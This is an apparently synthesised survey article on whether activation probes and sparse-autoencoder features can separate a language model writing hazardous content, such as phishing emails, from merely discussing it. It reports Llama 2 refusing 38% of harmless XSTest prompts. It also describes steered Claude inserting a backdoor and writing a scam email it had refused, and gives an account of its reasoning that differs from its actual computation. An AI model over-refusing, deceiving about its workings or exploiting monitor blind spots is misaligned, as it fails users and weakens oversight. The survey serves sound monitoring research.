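# Can internal activations separate exercising a capability from merely discussing it?

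## What separates carrying out a hazardous task from talking about it?

An activation monitor is a small program that reads a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and estimates whether someone is using the model harmfully. Developers like the idea because the model has to compute those numbers anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. A model asked about phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) may write one for the user to send, explain how they work, critique one that the user pastes in, translate one into another language, or refuse. The difficulty is that much the same vocabulary can appear in all five cases, even though a bank would want its staff trainer to get the explanation and hardly anyone would want a fraudster to get the email.

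A model exercises a capability when it produces the hazardous result: a usable artefact such as a phishing email, instructions detailed enough to follow, or an action taken through a tool such as a mail program. It discusses the capability when it explains, critiques, classifies, quotes or refuses without producing that result. Translating a phishing email usually counts as exercise, because the translation is a working phishing email that can be used on new victims. Critiquing one counts as discussion unless the model also supplies an improved version.

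Philosophers draw a related distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. According to the entry, philosophers still dispute exactly how to draw the line, and words can be used and mentioned at the same time. For example, a newspaper that reports a court as saying that a law "makes no sense" uses those words to convey the court's view and also mentions them as the court's own.

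Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, carried the distinction into content moderation. Counterspeech is a reply that rebuts a hateful or false post, and it often has to repeat the offending phrase to do so. GPT-4, the best of the three models they tried at telling use from mention, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. Newer models presumably do better. The way the error spread is still instructive, though: where GPT-4 had confused the two, it went on to flag the harmless reply as hateful or false 16% of the time, against under 5% where it had got the distinction right. (These were models judging finished text. Nobody looked at activations.)

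The analogy with use and mention only partly fits, because a quoted recipe can still be followed, whereas a quoted claim is no longer asserted. Someone who quotes a slur in order to condemn it has not abused anyone, but a training slide that reproduces a complete phishing email contains text that could be used for phishing. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, point out that anyone who asks a chatbot for a piece of writing is already talking about language. On their definition, "Tell me a joke" is talk about language and "What is the capital of France?" is not. A request for a phishing email is therefore, grammatically, talk about a text, yet the reply can exercise the capability in full. Whether it does depends on what the reply contains rather than on the grammar of the request.

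### Five things a monitor might detect

"Harmful" is a vague target for a monitor. In the phishing example, it could refer to the subject (phishing throughout), the act the user requests, what the model is about to do, what it has produced so far, or whether this user has permission to do this particular thing.

| The user asks the model to | The model is about to | What it produces | Exercised or discussed |
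|---|---|---|---|
| write an email to send | comply | a usable phishing email | exercised |
| write an email to send | refuse | a refusal | discussed |
| explain how such emails work | comply | an explanation | discussed |
| critique an email pasted in | comply | a list of weaknesses | discussed |
| translate an email | comply | a usable email in another language | exercised |

A monitor that responds only to the subject produces the same output for every row. One that responds to the requested act can distinguish the first row from the third but not from the second, because the first two rows contain the same request and differ only in the model's behavior.

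Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of that last gap in *Latent Safety Probes*. They trained two classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, one to recognise harmful requests and the other to predict unsafe replies. When a user asked the model for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first classifier gave the request a score of 0.998 out of 1 and the second gave it 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the model declined it. This is only one case, but it shows why a high score on requests is not, by itself, evidence of what a model will do.

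A model's plan can also differ from what it produces, since it may comply for a paragraph and then stop, or refuse at first and comply several turns later. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) handle this by splitting each conversation into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelling each chunk separately. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it then get different labels. A classifier trained on one label per conversation could score well while responding only to the request.

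Unlike the other differences, permission can depend on facts outside the conversation. A company's security team may send fake phishing emails to its own staff to see who clicks, and its request to the model can match a fraudster's word for word. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats the correct verdict as depending jointly on the text of the request, the intent behind it and the context of use, which includes the user's role, target and authorisation. It gives the example of taking a malicious program apart during an authorised response to an attack and adapting the same program for unauthorised use, which involve the same technical vocabulary but call for opposite decisions. The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they may well reflect a user's claim to be a penetration tester (someone hired to break into a system to find its weaknesses), but they cannot show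 whether the claim is true. If an operator checked the user's identity and put the result into the prompt, the activations might carry it, but the information would come from the operator's check.

Most published tests stop at the second of these five, the requested act. Researchers collect requests, label them harmful or harmless, and train a classifier to tell them apart, without having the model carry any of them out.

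### Where the line falls in different fields

In chemistry and biology, a chatbot can only produce text unless someone has connected it to laboratory equipment. It can still explain how to synthesise a poison, and an explanation detailed enough to follow is itself the hazard. Textbooks describe how a nerve agent acts on the body, but a complete procedure for making one is something a reader could carry out, however educational the tone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition of the company's rules for its models, also uses detail as the test. It says a model should help people explore controversial subjects freely but should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

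The line between discussing a hazardous task and carrying it out is therefore a matter of degree. A reply may begin as a legitimate explanation and cross that line partway through, with no separate act to mark the change. Even large models that read the finished text seem to have trouble recognising it. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four large models to check texts separately for alarming wording, harmful intent by the author, and actionable detail. On a collection of texts about sensitive subjects such as drugs and self-harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90% of those that broke the wording rule and 20% of those that gave actionable detail. Llama 3.1 70B caught 99% of the texts with actionable detail, but mostly by flagging freely, since its overall accuracy on that criterion was 79%, compared with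 Gemini's 98%. The labels are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues derived them by formula from another model's ratings. Still, when the intent and detail criteria called for different verdicts on the same text, the models often gave the same verdict on both.

Cybersecurity is different because describing a flaw, writing code to exploit it and running that code can be separate steps. A model can describe a flaw in software without writing any code. It can also write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, to convince the software's maintainers that the flaw is real. If it has access to a command line, it can run the exploit on a test machine or on a stranger's server. Running the exploit happens at a definite time and place, so a monitor can in principle detect it as it happens. Writing the exploit is harder to judge, because the file that convinces a maintainer may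 be the same file that an intruder wants.

Alfano and colleagues build this into their data by sorting techniques into groups. They always count an objective as harmless if it uses purely defensive techniques, such as developing a patch, and as harmful if it uses purely offensive ones, such as deploying a worm. For techniques that serve both sides, such as scanning a network, the verdict depends on the purpose. A language model then labels each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If its answers lead to conflicting verdicts, the chunk gets no label and does not contribute directly to the training signal. This is a sensible way to keep errors out of the training data, but it also means that the probe gets the least direct training on the chunks that are hardest to classify.

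So a result from one field may not carry over to another. A monitor could detect cyber misuse well because running a tool leaves a recognisable trace, but have no comparable signal when the hazard is another paragraph of text about chemistry.

### How to read a model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for that token, and these lists are the activations that monitors usually read. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list holds 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a 100-token request produces about 13 million numbers before the model begins its reply.

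The choice of token position matters because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so no position before the end of the request can reflect all of it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compare two positions. The instruction-end position is the last token of the user's request, where the model has first read all of it. A few fixed tokens then mark the start of the model's turn, and the last of these is the reply-start position. The model picks the first word of its reply from its activations there, so a plan to comply or refuse has to be readable at that point.

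Descriptions in the literature can blur the difference between reading the input and reading the coming reply. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) adds an empty model turn to the prompt, applies its classifier to the last token, and treats the result as a reading of the input rather than of the coming reply. But according to Mishra and colleagues, that token is close to where one would look for the coming reply.

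A model computes activations while reading other people's text as well as while writing its own, which further complicates the distinction between exercising a capability and discussing it. Alfano and colleagues passed recorded conversations through their model to get activations for training, and other models had produced some of the recordings. The activations from those recordings come from a model reading about an attack that a different model carried out.

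The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Write *h* for the list of activations at the chosen layer and position. A linear probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a list *w*, plus a constant *b*, and computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. If *h* were only two numbers long, say (3, 1), with weights (0.5, −1) and *b* = 0.2, the score would be 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Training consists of finding weights that give high scores to the examples labelled harmful and low scores to the rest. The monitor then flags anything above a threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes a consequence of the formula: the score depends only on how far *h* extends along the direction *w*, so the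 activations can change a great deal in other directions without moving it.

The label determines what the probe learns to predict, because nothing in the formula refers to harm. In Tsatsos's experiments, the label is whether a well-calibrated model ought to refuse the prompt. For the second classifier in the domestic violence example, it was whether the model's actual reply was unsafe. The layer also matters, and there is no standard choice. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one that worked best on the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, that layer varied between 12 and 23 depending on the prompts in the training set.

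Researchers must decide in advance what a probe should look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable concept, and researchers call them features. The rebuilding can be quite accurate. Tsatsos cites an earlier measurement in which swapping a layer's activations for the rebuilt version kept about 99% of a Mistral-7B chat model's performance at predicting the next word. The features' names are less reliable, because researchers base them on the texts on which they see each feature respond. A feature named "phishing" might respond to the subject, to the act of writing a phishing email, or to both.

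### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Researchers mostly report how well a probe ranks items, usually as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a working monitor has to use one. Its detection rate (the share of harmful items it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags) then matter too.

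A monitor can have a good AUROC but no good threshold. Suppose it scores 10 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Of the harmless requests, 90 are about recipes and homework and score below every harmful request. The other 10 come from people doing legitimate security work and score above every harmful request. A random harmful request then scores higher than a random harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful request also flags all 10 security requests, so the monitor can't detect anything harmful without a false-positive rate of at least 10%.

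False alarms are a bigger problem on real traffic because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The best threshold available catches all 100 but also flags 9,990 harmless requests, so about 99% of the flagged requests are harmless.

The AUROC also depends on which harmless items the researchers include. Adding another 900 recipe requests to the example raises it to 0.99, even though the monitor is unchanged and still flags every security worker. Careful studies therefore use hard negatives (harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones) and matched pairs (a harmful and a harmless request with the same subject and similar phrasing).

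Matched pairs can also mislead, as Schwarz describes. For example, the harmful and harmless requests in three pairs might score 9 and 8 on phishing, 5 and 4 on poisons, and 2 and 1 on picking locks. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a threshold that catches all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones, and a threshold that flags no harmless requests catches only the harmful phishing request. This happens because the score depends mostly on the subject and only slightly on the requested act. A monitor has to judge each request without seeing its matched partner, so a higher score within pairs does not help it much. Schwarz found this pattern in probes on real models.

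### What the words alone give away

In most datasets of harmful and harmless requests, the two kinds use visibly different words. Because the model computes its activations from those words, a probe could do well just by detecting vocabulary. A text-only baseline can check for this by training a classifier on the same examples and labels, using only the words.

The simplest text-only baseline counts words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a prompt into a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number rises with how often the word occurs in the prompt and falls with how common it is across all prompts, so "malware" counts for more than "the". A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word, just as a probe learns a weight for each activation. A stronger baseline uses sentence embeddings, where a separate small model turns the whole sentence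 into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Mishra and colleagues train their text-only classifiers on the same examples as their probes, so any difference comes from the representation and not from the data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show why the check is needed. Their probes classified requests with over 98% accuracy when the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same collections, mostly above 95%. The probes' high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they had found anything in the model beyond the prompt's vocabulary.

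A weak baseline can make a probe's small advantage look large. Li and colleagues' probes beat a crude search for refusal phrases by about 0.40 AUROC. Against the best single safety classifier that reads text, they led by 0.018 in spotting harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 in predicting unsafe behaviour. The researchers picked those classifiers after seeing the results, so these two gaps are only rough, but both are clearly much smaller than 0.40.

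Putting the same alarming words in both classes makes the words less informative. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *XSTest* to study models that refuse too much. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in ten types of 25. Some rely on double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), others on a harmless target or setting (killing weeds in the garden, building a weapon in Minecraft), and others on plain definitions or well-known history. They then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, to killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright, and it refused 24 of the 25 that mentioned violence in a safe setting such as a video game.

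Tsatsos found that the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, while probes on four models reached between 0.88 and 0.93. This is decent evidence that a probe can detect something in a request that simple word statistics miss, though the probes' lead shrank on prompts from another source, to 0.03 for one model. The evidence covers only requests, since Tsatsos didn't measure any model's behaviour. The XSTest requests are also easy, because Röttger and colleagues meant all 250 harmless prompts to be clearly safe, and each is a single English sentence. None resembles a request from someone whose job is to take malicious programs apart. Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but they flagged most of the harmless requests in the main set of matched pairs.

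## Do a model's internal features mark the act or only the subject?

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so it could in principle find separate directions for discussing phishing and for writing a phishing email, if the model's activations contain both. But most published safety-related features seem to mark subjects rather than acts, and some matter both when a model reads about a hazard and when it produces one.

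### How an autoencoder finds features

The best-known evidence comes from a model that is now old. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They used activations from halfway through the layers, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Write *x* for the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature,

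*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

which is the formula for a linear probe with negative scores set to zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each in proportion to its strength:

rebuilt *x* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights and directions so that the rebuilt list is close to the original while the features' total strength stays low. Keeping the total strength low pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with only a few features. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

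The autoencoders were trained on text that resembled Claude's pretraining data and included no conversations between a user and an assistant. Their training data therefore included many activations from Claude processing text about backdoors and scams, but none from Claude answering a user who wanted one.

A feature's name reflects the texts that activate it, but the model might not use the feature afterwards. Steering tests whether changing the feature changes the model's output. Templeton and colleagues set one feature's strength to a chosen value at every token and passed the altered activations to the remaining layers. They typically needed values well above the feature's natural maximum. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times that maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a simpler, common version that adds a multiple of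 the feature's direction to the activations.

### Discussion, performance and refusal

One of Claude's features activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside, although the autoencoder used to find it was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues artificially increased the feature's activation, Claude added a backdoor to the code it was writing, including a variable named "socket_backdoor".

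The scam-email feature behaves similarly. The texts that activate it most include both scam emails and online posts about spam people receive. When asked for an email requesting money, Claude normally refused, saying this could be fraud. With the feature set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000.

A harmless example comes closest to the philosophers' distinction between use and mention. An addition feature fires on the name of a function in computer code if that function adds numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It is also among the ten features that contribute most when Claude works out what such code would output. When Templeton and colleagues switched the feature on in code that involved no addition, Claude responded as if it had to add. So a feature that responds to the name of an operation also helps carry it out.

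Features of this kind also contribute to refusals. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for instructions to make methamphetamine, let the reply begin with "I", and estimated how much each active feature contributed to the next word, "cannot". A general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, contributed the most.

A monitor can therefore detect the subject from one of these features, but it can't determine from that feature alone whether the model is explaining the hazard, producing it or refusing to produce it. This is an inference from several examples, none of which shows the same feature in all three roles. Steering shows that an abnormally strong backdoor feature can cause Claude to write a backdoor, but not how strongly the feature fires when Claude writes one without steering.

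Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". They also found that questions about Claude's own nature activated features for destructive AI, but suggested that Claude might use such a feature to explain that its makers had trained it to be harmless.

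Abstract features are still useful for monitoring, because a monitor that recognised scams only in English emails would miss a scam in Korean or in a screenshot. Templeton and colleagues found a security feature that responded to both vulnerable code and prose about vulnerabilities, and they hoped that an autoencoder trained on abstract discussion of a danger would also catch concrete instances. This would be especially useful for rare hazards, where there are few real examples to train on and collecting more would be dangerous. But a detector that recognises real instances by their similarity to abstract discussion will also respond to the discussion. A developer who mainly fears missing something may accept these false positives, but they are a much bigger problem for one who wants to keep toxicologists as customers.

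### Are there separate features for the act?

Some feature labels do suggest a finer division. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tabulates safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One is labeled "Concerns or discussion of risk of terrorism or other malicious attacks", and another "Descriptions of people planning terrorist attacks". There are also separate features for biological weapons as a topic and for the making of weapons or drugs.

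These labels still describe text that Claude reads. A newspaper report of a trial describes people planning an attack, and a chemistry lecture may describe how someone makes a drug. The division also seems to depend on the autoencoder. Only 7 of the 22 features in the table had a recognisable counterpart among the published features of the largest autoencoder, and the phishing feature was not one of them. The published lists were probably incomplete, so the true overlap may be higher.

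Training an autoencoder on more relevant data doesn't obviously help it learn features for the act rather than the subject. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) adapted one to safety prompts and any replies that came with them, so it could have learned features for complying and refusing. But most of the safety features that appeared afterwards represented harmful topics, such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes.

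It is more promising to divide features by what they do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the words it writes. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, amplifying features with high input scores and low output scores had little meaningful effect on the text, while features with high output scores steered it well. This suggests choosing features for a monitor by their effect on the reply rather than by the texts that activate them. However, the output score is measured by amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt, so it shows only what the feature can cause. A monitor would also need features that activate when the model acts without that intervention.

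### A bioweapons classifier built on many features

If single features are too coarse, a classifier can use thousands of them together. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this later in 2024 in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they described as preliminary work. They trained linear classifiers, some on features and some on raw activations, to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. All of this evidence concerns prompts, not what a model wrote in reply.

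Classifiers built on features and on raw activations performed about equally well. On synthetic prompts, features matched or slightly beat raw activations, as long as the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the one dataset labelled "human", raw activations from the last token had a small lead. The difference was larger when the researchers translated the synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them as strings of letters and digits. Features then reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. In one example, the raw-activation classifier gave different verdicts on a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia depending on whether it was written in ordinary spelling or text-message shorthand. The feature classifier correctly called both versions harmless. Abstract features would ideally have this advantage,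 but here it helps the classifier recognise meaning in an unfamiliar form. It doesn't particularly help the classifier tell whether someone wants an explanation or a procedure.

Because features come with descriptions, Bricken and colleagues could inspect what their classifier had learned. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several datasets, which suggests that those datasets shared the same accidental pattern. Performance on the human dataset did not change.

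The classifier's mistake is understandable, because a request for a formatted essay is often a request for discussion. The request's style is therefore a real clue, but the hazard depends on how much usable detail the answer contains.

### Features against plain probes

Later comparisons have mostly favoured plain probes. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested plain probes and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar data because they thought a few meaningful concepts would carry over more reliably than thousands of raw numbers.

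Their data included a direct test of use and mention. They wrapped some harmful requests in instructions that made them innocuous, such as asking the model to count the words in the request or to ignore it. The test set used two wrappers absent from training, which asked the model to repeat the request in capitals or to find synonyms for its key words. Other harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, and kept their harmful label. The same request could therefore be labeled harmful or innocuous, depending on what the user wanted done with it.

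A plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test set. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it transferred to the test set less well than the plain probe did. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The probe's score is the best sign so far that activations can separate a request to act on dangerous words from a request to handle them as text. But telling "repeat this in capitals" from a role-playing jailbreak may be easy. Smith and colleagues report only one figure for the whole test set, which also contains more ordinary requests, and they don't compare the probe with a text-only baseline. Plain probes have done much worse in other tests. Mishra and colleagues found that they weaken on reworded requests, and cite Schwarz's AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69 for separating harmful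 from harmless requests on the same topic.

Smith and colleagues considered that the features may have done worse because harmful intent is not a simple mixture of a few concepts, or because the autoencoder failed to learn the right ones. Part of the reason is that it evidently discards information that helps identify harmful requests. When they trained a plain probe on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder instead of the originals, the probe's AUROC on the test set fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

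The pattern extends beyond safety. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then repeated the selection with feature-based probes added. Feature-based probes were picked for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the final test. On eight tasks where the data changed, such as by a switch of language, they often generalised worse than a plain probe. The two studies share two researchers, so they are not fully independent.

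In contrast, OpenAI's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports that features outperformed raw activations on GPT-4o when the classifier used each feature's maximum across the passage. One task was to detect harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled by hand. The disagreement may come partly from what each study tried to detect. Violent content can occur anywhere in a passage, so taking the maximum over all tokens makes sense, whereas Smith and colleagues suspected that information about a request's harmfulness collects in Gemma at the token that ends the user's turn. A passage can also contain violence whether the model wrote the violent story or refused to, so success at this task shows only that the classifier recognises the subject.

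### How far to trust a feature's name

There are hundreds of thousands of features or more, too many to name by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate a feature and have it write a short description. They then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature activates in other texts.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated parts of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B and found feature labels that would mislead a monitor. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on a camera's exposure setting. One labelled "references to coffee" fired on "coffin", and when they suppressed it, the model wrote about a casket instead. Another coffee feature, from an earlier layer, matched its label in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues picked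 their examples to illustrate problems, so these cases don't show how common the problems are.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) scored the descriptions of 16,384 features on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The results were discouraging, with only 288 (1.8%) scoring above 0.75 and 46% scoring below 0.5. A general-purpose model may well do better than one built for medical images.

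Even a good score can hide errors. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, where a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate some other feature. For example, a phishing feature might not activate on phishing emails about parcel deliveries because a parcel feature activates instead. Checking one feature at a time misses this, since each looks sensible on its own. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) adds that one description often fits many features, and cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

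*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that reappear when training is repeated have more accurate descriptions and more often concern how words function in context. Features that appear in only some runs tend to track spelling, capitals and punctuation. A developer could build a monitor from only the stable features, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) still calls the reliability of automatic labels an open concern.

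Better feature labels would not be enough to separate exercising a capability from discussing it. A feature that fires on both an article about phishing and a phishing email fits the label "phishing", so it gets a perfect score when the check is whether the label fits.

### Strengths and combinations

The strength of a feature's activation does not seem to show whether a model is exercising a capability or discussing it. Strength still matters, because *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature, at its median strength, fires on text unrelated to the bridge, and only its strongest activations fit its label. An alarm triggered by any activation would go off constantly, while one with a high threshold would miss real cases. But Templeton and colleagues suggested that strength might reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present,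 or how central an example the text is. A lecture on backdoors is a very central example, and the backdoor feature's strongest examples include discussions, so a threshold on strength could flag a lecture before an actual intrusion.

Combining features can work better than using one alone. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for quotation marks and reported speech, which could in principle help identify mention. Suppose a phishing feature and a quotation feature each have a strength of 0 or 1, and a monitor computes phishing minus quotation. A phishing email scores 1, a quoted one scores 0, and ordinary text scores 0 or less, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The rule fails when someone copies the quoted email and sends it. A better combination would need to include how complete and practical the content is. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree along these lines, using one feature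 for mentions of dangerous pathogens and two for particular practical steps. The tree was easy to understand but classified prompts less accurately than their linear classifiers.

One could also measure a feature's effect on the model's output at a given moment. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a question that required it to work out which state a basketball player had played in and then name that state's capital. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. Measuring effect might therefore separate cases in which a feature is equally active. A harm feature that pushes the next word towards "cannot" is contributing to a refusal, and the same feature might push towards something else when the model complies. This method is slower than measuring activity, because someone has to choose which words to compare and trace the effect back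 through the model. Templeton and colleagues also called their basketball example somewhat cherry-picked.

None of these studies tested whether a set of features separates a model producing a hazardous result from the same model explaining it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos list the more general question, whether use and mention can be traced to a model's internal representations, as a direction for future research, and they cite no earlier work on it.

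## Does a model compute differently when it does a task than when it describes one?

Individual features often respond to a subject whether the model is reading about it or producing it, but the steps connecting those features could still differ. If writing a phishing email and explaining one use different parts of the network, a monitor might detect the difference even when the vocabulary is the same. This possible difference is the main reason to expect a usable signal in activations, and it has some experimental support. In most of the experiments below, the model performs a task, whereas most tests of safety monitors only involve classifying requests. But all the tasks are harmless, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities and copying sentences.

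### Adding, explaining and checking

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute built from 30 million features and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. The graph showed two parallel paths that together gave 95. One approximated the sum and ended in a feature for sums near 92. The other computed only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5.

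When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph shows a different procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while training more directly shaped the circuits that do the adding.

So a model's account of a task can be a poor guide to how it does the task. The example doesn't show what Claude computes while giving that account, because the researchers traced the graph back from "95" and report no graph for the explanation. The explanation also includes the sum 6 + 9 = 15, so the feature for adding 6 and 9 may well be active in both computations.

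Lindsey and colleagues found that feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A monitor for this feature would therefore detect addition in a reference list, even though nobody had asked for a sum.

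A second example is more encouraging. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Claude activates features for 4 + 5 that by default push it to answer "9". Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help lead it to multiply the 9 by 3 instead. The sum is the same whether Claude outputs it or multiplies it, but other activations reflect which it will do, and a monitor would need a signal of that kind.

These are selected successes, since the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Models also seem to differ in how they add, and researchers have described two methods that don't resemble carrying the 1. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that computes the sum's remainders after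 division by several numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, in parallel.

Checking a sum is a better parallel to critiquing a phishing email, and researchers have examined how models compute sums internally and how they check them. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions, some of which were wrong. All four could add the numbers correctly every time. But if a solution made the same mistake twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the models usually accepted it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of the test pairs correctly.

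The models were mostly checking whether the two stated results matched. This check happened in their lower and middle layers, whereas a probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers, after the check. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, Qwen caught most of the repeated errors. This is good evidence that doing and checking can use different parts of a model. But the separation also made the small models bad at checking, so a larger model that checks sums properly might have less separation. A monitor that relied on it could then get worse as models improved.

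### The same task from examples and from instructions

Researchers can also extract a function vector, a list of numbers that compactly represents a task, from a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model more likely to perform the task, even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

To build one for naming capital cities, researchers show the model prompts with worked examples (Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago) and record each head's average output, *ā*. They then shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer reveal the task. Setting one head at a time to its recorded average, they measure how far the correct answer recovers:

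effect of head *j* = P(correct answer, with head *j* set to *ā*ⱼ) − P(correct answer)

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, typically the top 20.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to plain instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Across about 50 simple tasks, the new vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors built from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Even 4 is more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would usually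 share none.

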